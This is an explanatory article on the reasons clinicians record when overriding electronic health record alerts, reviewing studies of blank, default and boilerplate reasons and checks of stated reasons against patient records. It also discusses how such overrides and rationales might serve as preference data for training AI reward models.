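# Learning from the Reasons Reviewers Give for Rejecting a Machine's Advice

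## What an override reason is and how an AI system could learn from it

An override reason is the explanation a person records when they go against a computer system's advice. Researchers have studied overrides for about two decades in medicine, where prescribing software interrupts doctors with warnings and invites those who proceed anyway to give a reason. These reasons now also interest people who train AI systems, because an expert's explanation for rejecting a machine's suggestion looks like ready-made training material.

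A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, gets an infection, and the doctor starts to order an antibiotic containing sulfamethoxazole. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, which raises the result of a blood test called the INR and increases the risk of bleeding. A window opens over the order with a warning about the interaction. The doctor may or may not read the warning, but picks "will monitor" from a short list of reasons for overriding it, and the order goes through.

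*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) compared the reason lists of ten US sites and pointed out that picking an entry like this one generally logs an intention but orders no test. Somebody still has to order the INR check separately, and may forget.

### What goes into the record

The software discussed here is a form of clinical decision support. ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, a page from the US government's office for health IT, defines this broadly as a digital tool that provides timely information about a particular person in order to improve care. The definition covers order sets, documentation templates and alerts. An alert is a warning or recommendation that the tool shows a clinician, often while the clinician is entering an order. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions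 of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* describes drug interaction alerts as interruptions that explain the interaction and its possible harm, often with advice to monitor the patient, change a dose or stop a drug.

An override is a reviewer's decision to go against an alert or recommendation. A reviewer is anyone who accepts, changes or rejects what a system recommends or produces, including the doctor with the antibiotic and an annotator who compares two chatbot answers. An override can be an action, as when a clinician places an order despite a drug warning, or an omission, as when a clinician gets a reminder about a screening test and doesn't order it.

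A reviewer can explain an override with a coded reason, picked from a list, or a free-text reason, which the reviewer types. Coded options in the lists that Wright and colleagues gathered include "Benefit outweighs risk", "Patient tolerated before", "Inaccurate warning" and "Defer to pharmacist". *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible reasons into six domains and 28 subdomains, with sample wording such as "Already performed", "Not my role" and "Too expensive for patient". Some samples contain a blank, such as "Contraindication: ____", which the developer is supposed to fill in before the tool goes live. The clinician therefore only selects a coded reason that the developer has worded.

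Often there is no reason at all, and the data formats allow for this. HL7, a standards body for health data, maintains a standard called CDS Hooks, under which a decision support service sends its recommendation to the record system as a "card" and can later receive feedback on what became of it. The feedback has to identify the card, and HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback definitions* allows two outcomes, accepted or overridden. The reason is an extra. In Vetter (2020), in *Using OverrideReason / Feedback outside suggestion*, a discussion of the standard's wording, one clinician dismisses a card without giving a reason while another rejects it with a coded reason and perhaps a typed comment. US certification rules took a similar line in ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024): record software had to let users give feedback data covering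 at least the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date and the location, with the user's own comments only "if applicable". (ONC has since removed and revised certification requirements in its *HTI-5 Final Rule*.)

### Why health systems collect reasons

Wright and colleagues found little literature on why anyone collects override reasons, but they list four common purposes.

1. A reason documents that the prescriber knew about the danger and had grounds for going ahead. That may matter if harm follows or the patient alleges malpractice.
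2. It informs colleagues. A hospital pharmacist who can see that the doctor considered the interaction may not need to phone and check. (Reasons rarely reach pharmacies outside the hospital, so the benefit there is small.)
3. Having to justify an override may discourage it.
4. The people who maintain the alerts can see which ones prescribers override, and why, and can improve them. If surgeons keep choosing "Benefits outweigh risks" for high-dose opioids after operations, to take an example from Boxwala and colleagues, the hospital might change the threshold for that alert.

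One click has to serve all four, though each calls for different wording. A doctor worried about a future lawsuit has reason to pick "Aware of interaction, will follow/monitor", which records that the doctor knew of the risk and planned to watch for it. That answer is almost useless to the team that maintains the alerts, because it doesn't show whether the warning was worth displaying. The team could do more with "This alert is NOT useful", an option at one site, but few doctors would want to hear those words in court after a patient had bled.

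Because patients increasingly have access to their own records, Boxwala and colleagues advise developers to keep the options respectful and nonjudgmental. That is sensible, but a clinician who doubts the patient would ever take the tablets may then choose "Patient prefers current plan". If the point of the form is to make clinicians think twice, what they enter hardly matters, because the effort of filling it in is enough to make them pause.

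Training an AI system is a fifth use, and probably not one that many of the people clicking had in mind.

### From a choice to a score

AI systems usually learn what people want from preference labels, which record that a person preferred one output or action to another but not why. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and clicks on the better answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect preferences and train a reward model on them, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model. A reward model learns to predict human preferences, taking in a prompt and an answer and outputting a single number.

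A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model connects these numbers with the clicks. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of a beating b is a's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If the strength of a is written as e raised to the power of a score R(a), and likewise for b, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by a's strength gives

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(R(a) − R(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

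The predicted chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when a leads by two points.

Training starts from the model's initial scores and penalises the model by −log sigmoid(R(chosen) − R(rejected)) for each pair. If the model scored the chosen answer two points higher than the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.13. If it scored the chosen answer two points lower, the penalty is about 2.13, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores come to reproduce the choices people made. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference data are not ground truth in the way that the labels in a mathematical dataset are, because people make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, and a labeler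 may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

An override can form the same kind of pair. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating what the clinician did as the preferred item and what the system recommended as the rejected one. This pair is in one respect richer than the chatbot kind, because the clinician came up with the alternative instead of choosing between two machine-generated ones. The paper presents a framework and has no results yet, but it clearly shows what a bare label leaves out.

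Suppose a system recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that guidelines favour for heart failure, and three clinicians override it. One has seen a potassium result that makes the drug a bad idea for this patient. Another agrees with the guideline but has never started anyone on the drug, doesn't trust his own skill, and refers the patient to a cardiologist. The third has no time to counsel the patient today and will do it next week. The data records all three simply as rejected recommendations. A reward model trained only on these records will score the drug lower each time, even though only the potassium result is evidence against the recommendation.

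An override label can even be wrong about whether the doctor rejected the advice. One of the coded reasons in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) is "will monitor as recommended". If the alert recommended monitoring, a doctor who continues the order and monitors the patient has followed the advice, but the record shows an override.

### What a rationale or a critique adds

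A rationale is a reviewer's explanation of why one output was better than another, or why an output deserved rejection. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two annotators comparing a long answer with a short one. One prefers the longer answer because it is complete, while the other prefers the shorter because it is concise. A model trained only on their labels may struggle to learn either preference, or may learn something wrong, such as that length is good in itself. With a rationale, each training example contains the prompt, the chosen answer, the rejected answer and a sentence explaining the choice. Developers can train on that sentence in several ways, for instance by having the model predict the explanation as well as the choice.

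A critique is a text about what is wrong or right with an output, often in enough detail for someone to revise it. For example, "The second paragraph dates the storming of the Bastille to 1798, and it was 1789" is a critique, because a person or a model could use it to correct the answer without seeing the alternative. "I preferred the other answer because it was more accurate" lacks that detail and is a rationale. Most override reasons are very short rationales, and one like "Will monitor" is barely even a rationale.

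### True, decisive, useful

Reasons can be valuable, but a "good reason" can mean one that is true, one that drove the reviewer's decision, or one that helps a learner. People easily confuse these meanings, and a reason can be good in one sense but not in another.

Accuracy is the easiest property to define. A reason is accurate if its factual content is true and the reviewer or a colleague kept any promise in it. Many reasons are promises, such as "will monitor", which is neither accurate nor inaccurate when the reviewer clicks it. A week later, one can check whether the INR test was done.

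A reason is operative if the reviewer might have decided otherwise without it. A post hoc reason is one that the reviewer constructed after the decision to justify it. If the doctor picks "Patient tolerated before", the reason may be accurate but post hoc. This would be the case if the patient did tolerate the drugs, but the doctor continues past every alert of this type and noticed the history only while looking for something to click. The history then played no part in the decision. An operative reason can also be false, as when a doctor goes ahead because she remembers this patient taking both drugs last year, but it was a different patient.

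How useful a reason is depends on what the learner is supposed to learn. "Not enough time" may be true and fully explain the override, yet it gives no information about whether the recommended treatment was right. A developer could still use it to decide when in the visit to show the reminder. A post hoc reason may also teach something. Suppose a doctor clicks through an alert from habit and, when asked why, writes that the warfarin patient's latest INR was low and another test is due tomorrow. A better alert ought to take into account the latest INR and the timing of the next test, even if she misread the result.

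Just and colleagues propose measuring part of this by how much a rationale helps someone who already has the prompt and both answers predict which answer the annotator preferred (the conditional mutual information between rationale and preference). A comment like "reviewed", which an annotator could attach to either choice, adds nothing. This measure isn't enough to tell whether a rationale helps a learner, because "the first answer is better" gets the highest possible score by revealing the choice but is no help with the next pair of answers.

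None of the three questions settles whether the override was right. An override is appropriate if independent experts judge it clinically justified, whatever reason the reviewer recorded. In the warfarin example, experts would probably approve the override if no other antibiotic would work, the doctor had already lowered the warfarin dose, and an INR test was booked for Thursday. But suppose the doctor is in a hurry and picks "This is not clinically significant" as the reason. The record is still sound as a preference label, but a system that learned from the reason would learn that these two drugs can be combined without precautions, which could hurt the next patient. A poor decision can also have an accurate reason. For example, a doctor might override the warning because the patient tolerated the combination before, which is true, even though his kidneys have since failed.

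AI systems that explain their judgments can also judge correctly but give the wrong reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. In one example, the answers concern the causes of the French Revolution, and one of them blames mainly the weakness of Louis XVI. The model correctly chooses the other, but its critique describes both answers as factually correct and praises the winner for its structure, whereas the human annotator had objected to historical inaccuracies in the loser. With only two options, a right choice is weak evidence of a right reason, and a training signal based on the choice alone would give that critique the full reward.

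## Blank, default and boilerplate reasons

In the medication records that researchers have counted, reviewers often leave the override reason blank, so developers have nothing to verify. What reviewers do enter depends heavily on the form's design.

### A mandatory field that accepted a space

*Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues, 2007) covers overrides at six US Veterans Affairs medical centres from July 2003 to June 2004. The software classed drug interactions as "critical" or "significant". Prescribers who overrode a critical alert had to type a reason in free text. A pharmacist received the reason with the order and checked the prescription before it was dispensed.

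Prescribers overrode 291,890 alerts, 72% of them critical. They gave no reason for 53% of the critical overrides, even though the field was mandatory, probably because the software accepted a press of the space bar or enter key as a reply. Grizzle and colleagues didn't log keystrokes, so this is an inference, but it is hard to see how else so many orders could have gone through without a reason.

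Two pharmacists on the team then rated whether each reason would help a colleague who had to approve the order. To count as useful, a reason had to show that the prescriber knew about the interaction and had done something to limit the harm. They rated about 43% of the reasons given for critical overrides as useful, or 20% of all critical overrides once blanks are included. The raters saw no patient records, so they could judge how a reason read but not whether it was true. They were also fairly strict, and rejected "Patient has been taking combination" unless the prescriber added that the patient had tolerated it. A busy doctor who types those words probably means that nothing bad has happened, but the pharmacist would have to phone to be sure.

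Some reasons may have been attached to the wrong alert. About 4% of overrides of alerts rated significant rather than critical carried a reason, although prescribers normally had no way to enter one there. If a prescribing session set off several alerts and at least one was critical, the software prompted the prescriber for a single comment and attached it to all of them. If a doctor typed "INR on Thursday" about warfarin, the same words could therefore appear on a second interaction she hadn't commented on. A misplaced comment is worse than a blank in training data because it looks like a reason. According to *Doctors override automated alerts on potential drug interactions*, a US government summary of the study, some of the typed reasons were sarcastic.

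### The same alerts with two forms

*Coded entry versus free-text and alert overrides* (Seidling, Paterno and colleagues, 2010) describes a natural experiment that bears on whether a menu would have helped. Two hospital prescribing systems used the same database of drug interactions, but doctors on one picked their override reason from a list while doctors on the other typed it. The researchers compared only alerts that appeared in both systems and that doctors had to acknowledge, which came to 15,636 in a year.

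The coded reasons matched the free-text ones in only 46% of cases. Doctors who could type their own reasons gave many that weren't on the list. They often wrote that the alert was inappropriate and explained why, which is what a team repairing the alerts would most like to know. But they also made many spelling mistakes and wrote "will monitor as recommended" in 209 different ways.

A current language model could put those 209 phrasings into one group with little trouble, so this drawback of free text has shrunk since 2010. The drawback of the list remains, because no model can recover an explanation that the doctor had no chance to type. The 46% needs some caution because the two systems had different doctors and patients, which may explain part of the mismatch.

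Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, avoided that problem by having the same 20 prescribers use both kinds of form in a simulation. When prescribers chose from predefined reasons instead of typing, the number of clinically appropriate reasons rose by a median of three. The team had also changed the timing and navigation of the override screen, so the menu may not explain the whole increase. And a menu with only sensible entries will produce sensible-looking reasons no matter who clicks on it. The two studies are compatible, since doctors can convey more by typing even though choosing from a menu leaves a tidier record.

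### What the menu contains

Menus of override reasons ranged from 3 to 100 options across the ten US sites that Wright and colleagues compared. Prescribers at these sites overrode about 2.8 million interaction alerts in 2016 and gave a coded reason for 2.01 million of them. The researchers sorted all 177 options into twelve categories, and three categories accounted for 78% of the reasons given: "will monitor or take precautions", "not clinically significant" and "benefit outweighs risk".

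The 78% largely reflects how doctors at one site used a menu of 16 items, so it doesn't show what American doctors in general think about interaction alerts. That site required a reason for every override and supplied 1.34 million of the 2.01 million reasons, about two-thirds. Also, only five of the ten sites had any option in the "will monitor" category, the most popular one. At the other five, a doctor who planned to monitor the patient had to pick something else, type a comment where the site allowed it, or leave the reason out.

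Seven sites had options that made no sense for a drug interaction, such as "Patient is NOT Pregnant" and "Barrett's Esophagus". Many sites used one list for every kind of medication alert, in some cases because their software allowed nothing else. Half of the 177 options were irrelevant in this way, and prescribers chose them 84,911 times, about 4% of all reasons given. This is good evidence, even without the patient's chart, that some people click without reading. A few of these answers may have been reasonable. For example, the researchers put "Will cancel the NSAID" in this group, but it could be a fair reply to a warning about an anti-inflammatory and a blood thinner. The 4% also probably misses most careless clicks, since a doctor who picks at random from a list of relevant options can't be told apart from one who chose carefully.

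Wright and colleagues suspect that when a list is long, many users pick the top item or a random one. They couldn't test this because they had no data on the order of the options or on how many fitted on the screen. List length alone doesn't explain how often users give a reason. The site with 100 options got reasons for 12% of its overrides, which fits the suspicion, but of two sites with only three options, one got reasons for 8% and the other for 82%.

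Medical Economics (2025) reported a trial that gives another reason for caution about long lists. Physicians who saw two, three or four alternatives to a planned painkiller were more likely to depart from the plan than physicians who saw one, contrary to a well-known 1995 finding that extra alternatives push doctors towards the default. However, the physicians were choosing treatments rather than reasons, and they saw at most four alternatives, far fewer than in a list of 100.

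#### Options with no clinical content

Some menus give even a conscientious doctor no informative reason to pick. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined two hospitals in Riyadh, where physicians overrode 4.23 million alerts in two and a half years, 95% of the total. Physicians had to select a reason from a menu and were then prompted for free text. The reason recorded for 37.7% of the overrides was "No Overridden Reason Selected". Judging only by its wording, this may be a default that physicians left in place. Another 43.4% were recorded as "Physician Approved Override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert.

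Most of the remaining options were similar, such as "Physician Clinical Judgement" and "Pharmacist Reviewed Allergy". They record who looked at the alert or made the decision, but no facts about the patient or the drug. Physicians also selected some reasons for the wrong alerts. They chose "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 drug interaction alerts, so they must have chosen it for other types of alert at least 19,500 times. Most of the alerts in these hospitals were about duplicate orders.

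Physicians typed something in only 13,461 of the 4.2 million overrides, less than half a percent, and 68% of those entries (about 9,000) were nonsense, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". The intelligible entries included "allowed by doctor" and a more useful note, which said that a patient was struggling with refills that fell due at different times and had therefore received all the prescriptions that day. This note explained a duplicate order in a way that no option on the menu could have.

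Other menus do offer clinical reasons, but a few stock phrases dominate. Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) and found that "will monitor", "patient tolerated before" and similar reasons were among the most common for several types of alert. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), which covers 6,551 overrides at one hospital, promises to monitor or to adjust the dose, together with earlier tolerance, made up 86%. Choosing "other" doesn't guarantee an explanation either. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, providers chose it for 98 overrides and typed an explanation for 18. The stock phrases may still be true, since a doctor who repeatedly enters "will monitor" may well monitor every patient.

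#### A menu without disagreement

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied an alert that recommended blood pressure treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease. The alert was a hard stop, so primary care doctors at 15 clinics had to accept it, defer it or give a reason for overriding it. They overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. Apart from "other", the menu of reasons had four options: "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will order different dose", "will discuss with patient" and "will review chart". All four say what the doctor will do next, so a doctor who overrode the alert because the advice was wrong could only choose "other".

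The four promises made up 89% of the override reasons. Samal and colleagues infer from the popularity of three of them that doctors had read and understood the recommendation and had good grounds to wait. They may be right, but doctors who hadn't read it would have had to choose from the same list. Doctors expressed disagreement in the typed comments, for example "Does not have CKD" and "white coat syndrome" (blood pressure that is high only in the clinic). One doctor typed "x". Another, interrupted by the alert (a "BPA") when opening the chart, wrote "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT".

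The study also shows that ordinary records reveal little about the effect of menu order. Users chose the first option in the paper's list most often (283 times) and the second least often (11 times). The first may also have been popular because repeating a high reading is sensible. A hospital would have to shuffle the options between users to separate the effect of position from that of content, and none of these studies did that.

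The evidence on defaults is slightly better, though it concerns orders rather than reasons. The same alert came with a medication order already ticked. In four cases a doctor seems to have signed such an order by mistake, and one patient wrote in to ask about a drug on their medication list that they had never taken. A preselected reason can presumably get into the record by accident just as easily.

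### Making people answer

The best test of mandatory fields used a prompt for a prognosis instead of an override reason. Musser, Senior and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Comparison of Electronic Health Record Alert Types in Eliciting Responses*, asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient with gynaecological cancer died within six months. The last digit of the patient's record number determined which of three versions the clinician saw. One was a pop-up that required a response when the clinician opened the chart, one required a response before the clinician could close it, and one was a small yellow banner that the clinician could ignore. Both compulsory versions had a button to postpone the question. The trial covered 685 patients and 1,786 visits.

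| Version | Visits with a yes or no | Responses that were yes or no | "No" among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required on opening the chart | 94.8% | 68.0% | 10.3% |
| Required on closing the chart | 90.1% | 88.4% | 7.0% |
| Optional banner | 19.7% | 98.3% | 13.6% |

Requiring a response produced almost five times as many visits with a real answer. A smaller share of the responses were real answers (68%, compared with 98% when responding was optional), mainly because clinicians pressed the button to put the question off. This comparison makes the optional version look better than it was, since clinicians who didn't want to answer the banner could ignore it.

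The last column matters more for learning from the answers. "No" meant that the clinician wouldn't be surprised by the patient's death, and it came with a request to document a conversation about the goals of care. Clinicians answered "no" less often when closing the chart than when opening it. The patients were randomised, so the timing of the question probably changed the answer, although the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). Musser and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have been less willing to flag a patient who had already gone home. "No" was most common on the optional banner, perhaps because clinicians tended to click it when they were already worried. If optional override reasons work the same way, they come disproportionately from cases where the reviewer had something to say, and a model that learns from them would be trained on an unrepresentative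 set of overrides.

People also avoid compulsory questions when they can. In 2023, three emergency departments added the same kind of question to their admission orders. Clinicians could admit a patient by two routes, and the question was first added only to the quicker one. *Effect of a Clinical Decision Support Tool for Identifying Patients* (2025), which covers 53,897 admissions, reports that clinicians initially shifted to the other route, which took more work, and that resistance eased once both routes had the question. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in those months may have contributed.

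The kidney disease alert also let doctors click "remind me next visit" without giving a reason, and they did so for 14.6% of the alerts. Samal and colleagues can't tell whether those doctors were short of time or were avoiding the list of reasons.

### Habit

In *Alert override as a habitual behaviour* (2017), Baysari and colleagues argued, from observing and interviewing physicians, that many habitually dismissed alerts without much thought. Wang, Goh and colleagues looked for this habit in the logs of a Singapore hospital campus in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (2022). They tracked a new alert for urinary catheters left in too long, following it from its first day through 66,049 appearances to 1,152 physicians.

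They gave each physician a habit strength H, which starts at zero and changes after every alert:

H(next) = H + α(a − H)

Here a is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α is a small number that sets how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.1, one dismissal raises H from 0 to 0.1, a second to 0.19, and ten in a row to about 0.65. If the physician then acts on an alert, H falls to about 0.59.

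Physicians dismissed 91% of the alerts. They dismissed 72.5% within three seconds and 13% within one second. Their average time fell from 5.9 seconds at the first alert to 2.4 seconds at the 60th. For a given physician, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher when H was one standard deviation higher.

This pattern is consistent with habit, but it could have other causes. H is a running average of the physician's past behavior, so any lasting cause of dismissals raises both H and the chance of another dismissal. The alert also reappeared every time a physician opened the patient's record, until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it. A physician who dismisses it for the eighth time for the same patient may be fast because they already know its contents.

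The study measured dismissals, for which physicians didn't have to give a reason. It didn't test whether people also choose their reasons from habit, but this is plausible, since a physician who closes a window in two seconds is unlikely to start deliberating because it contains a menu of reasons.

A quick response to an alert doesn't show that the clinician ignored it. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026), clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge an alert about sinus infections, and a quarter of the responses took four seconds or less. The share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment still rose from 7% to 30% after the alert went live.

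### Sound decisions with empty reasons

A blank reason field doesn't mean the doctor made a bad decision. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026), a review, warns against equating an override with fatigue, inattention or unsafe care, since the alert may be a duplicate or the clinician may know of an exception. Grizzle and colleagues suggest that the Veterans Affairs prescribers may have left the field blank because their colleagues could open the patient's record anyway, or because they saw the alert as a private aid rather than a message to the pharmacist. They also cite a study in which an expert panel reviewed patients' records and judged 95.6% of overrides appropriate.

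A rough calculation from the Saudi figures suggests that more than four in five of the overrides with empty reasons were appropriate. Across the two hospitals, 81% of overrides had an empty reason, meaning either no reason or "Physician Approved Override". Two pharmacists checked 307 overrides against the patients' records and judged 79% of them appropriate. They had sampled roughly equal numbers from most types of alert, although duplicate orders made up about 80% of all overrides. Weighting each type by how often it occurred gives about 87%, but this is imprecise because the figure for duplicates rests on 37 cases. If 87% of overrides were appropriate and 81% had an empty reason, at least 68% of all overrides must have been both, which is about 84% of those with empty reasons.

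A developer could therefore keep the preference label from such an override and discard the reason. The pharmacist who has to approve the prescription is worse off, because a blank reason leaves her to do the whole check herself. The developer still can't tell which overrides belong to the other 13%. When Saudi physicians overrode alerts about a newly recorded drug allergy, the reviewers checked 37 of the overrides and considered 21 inappropriate. The reason "Physician Approved Override" would look the same on those 21 as on the 16 appropriate ones.

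## Stated reasons checked against patient records

Most of the reasons that Samal and colleagues counted were promises of a test or a new dose, which someone can check only by looking in the patient's record later. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* checked several coded reasons this way in 36 primary care practices attached to two Harvard teaching hospitals.

### Promises to monitor

Between 2009 and 2011, prescribers at these practices overrode 14,966 interaction alerts, about 60% of those they saw. The alerts warned of interactions likely to cause serious injury, and the hospitals had already trimmed the rules to reduce false alarms. To override an alert, a prescriber had to pick a reason. From the prescribers who had received at least 20 alerts, the researchers took the 62 with the highest override rates and drew eight overrides at random from each, 496 in all.

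A physician and a pharmacist first screened the drug pairs. They classed 158 overrides as inappropriate, mostly because the drugs were too dangerous to combine. One such pair was sildenafil and nitroglycerin, which together can make blood pressure fall sharply. Another pharmacist then read the patient records for the other 338 overrides to check whether they supported the stated reasons.

| Reason chosen | What the pharmacist looked for | Found |
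|---|---|---|
| "Will monitor as recommended" | A test ordered within a set time, such as three weeks for the INR or three days for methotrexate | 43 of 121 (36%) |
| "Will adjust dose as recommended" | The recommended change or, if the alert named no dose, monitoring and any change that proved necessary | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| "Patient has already tolerated combination" | Five half-lives of the more recently started drug had passed | 63 of 78 (81%) |
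| "Other", with nothing typed | A potential reason anywhere in the notes | 70 of 80 (88%) |

Prescribers who promised to monitor a patient ordered the test about a third of the time, even though the software offered to order follow-up tests when they overrode its advice. The pharmacist counted an order as monitoring whether or not the patient turned up for the test, and the time limits were lenient. A doctor who prescribed a week of antibiotics to a patient on warfarin could order the INR test two weeks after the last tablet and still be counted as having monitored the patient.

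The true figure is probably somewhat higher than 36%, because some patients may have had their tests outside the hospitals' network, where the pharmacist couldn't see them. With 121 cases, chance alone gives a range of roughly 27% to 44%, and the range is slightly wider because each prescriber contributed several cases. Even so, a lot of tests would have to be missing from the records for the promise of a test to be reliable.

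The paper doesn't report how often prescribers who chose other reasons ordered the same tests, so it doesn't show whether "will monitor" would help a learner predict testing. If that rate were 10%, the phrase would be informative, even though most prescribers who chose it didn't order the tests. If the rate were 36%, the same as for those who chose "will monitor", the phrase would not help.

The record supported the stated reason in 67 of 143 overrides by staff physicians, 49 of 59 by nurses and 33 of 34 by medical assistants. The comparison doesn't adjust for which reasons each group chose, so the gap may not mean that assistants are more honest. Someone who mostly renews old prescriptions and chooses "already tolerated", for example, hasn't promised to do anything later.

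#### What counts as tolerance

When a patient takes a drug regularly, its level in the body rises and then flattens out, reaching 1 − (1/2)^n of its final value after n half-lives. Five half-lives bring it to 31/32, or 97%, so a patient who passes the half-life rule has been exposed to nearly the full effect of the combination. The rule doesn't test whether anything went wrong, so a patient who spent a month with muscle pain from the two drugs would also pass.

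The paper's abstract misleadingly reports that prescribers claimed earlier use in 78 cases "despite no evidence to confirm this", but the results section gives support for 63 of the 78. Earlier use is the best supported of these coded reasons, though the abstract makes it look like the worst supported.

The verdict on an override also depended partly on the stated reason. The researchers sent an override for chart review if the prescriber had chosen "already tolerated", "no reasonable alternatives" or "other". They classed as appropriate all 78 overrides with "already tolerated" and all 80 with an unexplained "other", compared with 121 of the 218 where the prescriber promised to monitor. Two doctors who ordered the same risky pair of drugs could therefore get different verdicts because they had chosen different reasons. This makes the study's main figure, that 68% of overrides were appropriate,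 less independent of the stated reasons than it appears.

### "Other", with nothing typed

The notes contained a potential reason for the override in 70 of 80 cases where the prescriber picked "other" and left the text box empty. In 47 of them, the patient had been prescribed both drugs before, so the prescriber could probably have accurately chosen "already tolerated".

A promise to monitor fails if one particular test is missing, whereas a pharmacist who searches a long record for anything that might justify a prescription will usually find something, so these results don't show that an override with no stated reason is more reliable than one with a promise to monitor. The prescriber may never have thought of the reason the pharmacist found. The 70 cases do show that there were often reasonable grounds for an override when the prescriber wrote nothing on the form. A developer who wanted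 to know why those overrides were defensible would have learned more from the notes than from the override field.

### Claims that the alert is wrong

"Inaccurate warning" is a different sort of reason because it is a claim about the alert, not a promise. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) looked at how clinicians used it in six intensive care units over five months. They overrode 26,501 alerts. They didn't have to give a reason, but could choose one of up to six coded reasons, to which they couldn't add a comment. They chose "Inaccurate warning" for 268 of the overrides (1%). A pharmacist and a research assistant then reviewed the 93 of these that involved allergies, doses or drug interactions.

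They judged the override appropriate for 40 of 48 allergy alerts, 21 of 30 dose alerts and none of 15 interaction alerts.

Some of the allergy alerts were wrong. One patient's record listed an allergy to heparin together with the saline it came in, so the software warned against potassium chloride in saline. Another patient had reacted severely to seafood, which somebody had entered as an allergy to iodine, so the software warned against amiodarone, a heart drug that contains iodine. In 30 of the 40 appropriate cases, though, the patient had tolerated the drug before, and the menu had an option for that, "Patient tolerated before". Both answers would have been true, but the more specific one would have shown the hospital what to look for in the record. Clinicians corrected only one of the 48 allergy entries during the patient's stay in intensive care, so the next doctor could well have seen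 the same warning.

Many of the dose alerts were wrong because the software did not account for the patient's treatment. For example, it flagged suitable doses for some patients on dialysis.

Most of the interaction alerts warned about two drugs that both lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart takes to contract and recover electrically. Lengthening it can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. These warnings were correct. The researchers suggest that clinicians thought them inaccurate because intensive care staff watch patients so closely. If so, the clinicians meant that the warnings were unnecessary in intensive care and weren't denying that the drugs interact.

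There are two reasons, however, to be cautious about the finding that no interaction override was appropriate. First, the reviewers counted an override as inappropriate if the drug pair exposed the patient to the harm described in the alert, however rare that harm was. The researchers acknowledge that hardly any interaction alert can be inaccurate under this rule. Their one example of an inaccurate alert is a warning about ciprofloxacin and an antacid when the ciprofloxacin is given into a vein, since the two interact only in the gut. Second, the sample had only 15 interaction overrides. If one in five such overrides were really appropriate, a sample of that size would still contain no appropriate ones about 4% of the time.

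The 93 cases also don't represent intensive care doctors in general. Of the 493 clinicians who overrode alerts, only 22 used "inaccurate warning" as a reason for overriding the alerts under review, and one resident accounted for 24 of the cases. That resident chose other reasons for most overrides, which suggests that they chose this one deliberately. "Inaccurate warning" may be fairly trustworthy for allergies and doses because so few people bother to choose it.

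### Drugs the patient had already taken

Reading charts one by one limits a study to a few hundred overrides. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) avoided this limit in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* by having a computer compare a year of allergy alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital with the hospital's log of drugs given. Prescribers there saw 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, for 9,111 patients, and overrode 98.9% of them. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the drug before, and in 52%, the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded.

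Little of this shows in the reasons prescribers chose. They chose "Interaction noted, will take precautions" for 43% of overrides, although the alerts were about allergies. They chose "Chart Review: No action" for another 29% and "Essential therapy, will take precautions" for 15%. They chose "Allergy information not correct" for less than 0.5%.

The menu probably didn't let prescribers record earlier use, so it would be unfair to blame them for not mentioning it. None of the nine reasons in the paper's table, which cover about 94% of overrides, refers to it. *A cross-sectional observational study of high override rates of drug allergy alerts*, by Slight, Beeler and colleagues, includes Boston outpatient clinics whose menu did offer "patient has taken previously without allergic reaction". Prescribers there chose it for 57% of overrides. At the hospital in the same study, prescribers had no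 menu and typed their reasons, and again 57% amounted to earlier use without a reaction. Since the share was the same with and without a menu, the reason is probably common and not an artefact of the list.

Masud and colleagues suspect that the Alabama prescribers usually knew that the patient had tolerated the drug. If that knowledge drove the decision, prescribers should have overridden fewer alerts when the patient had never had the drug. But in the study's own figures, they overrode 98.8% of alerts with no earlier dose on record and 99.0% of those with one, which gives some reason to doubt the explanation.

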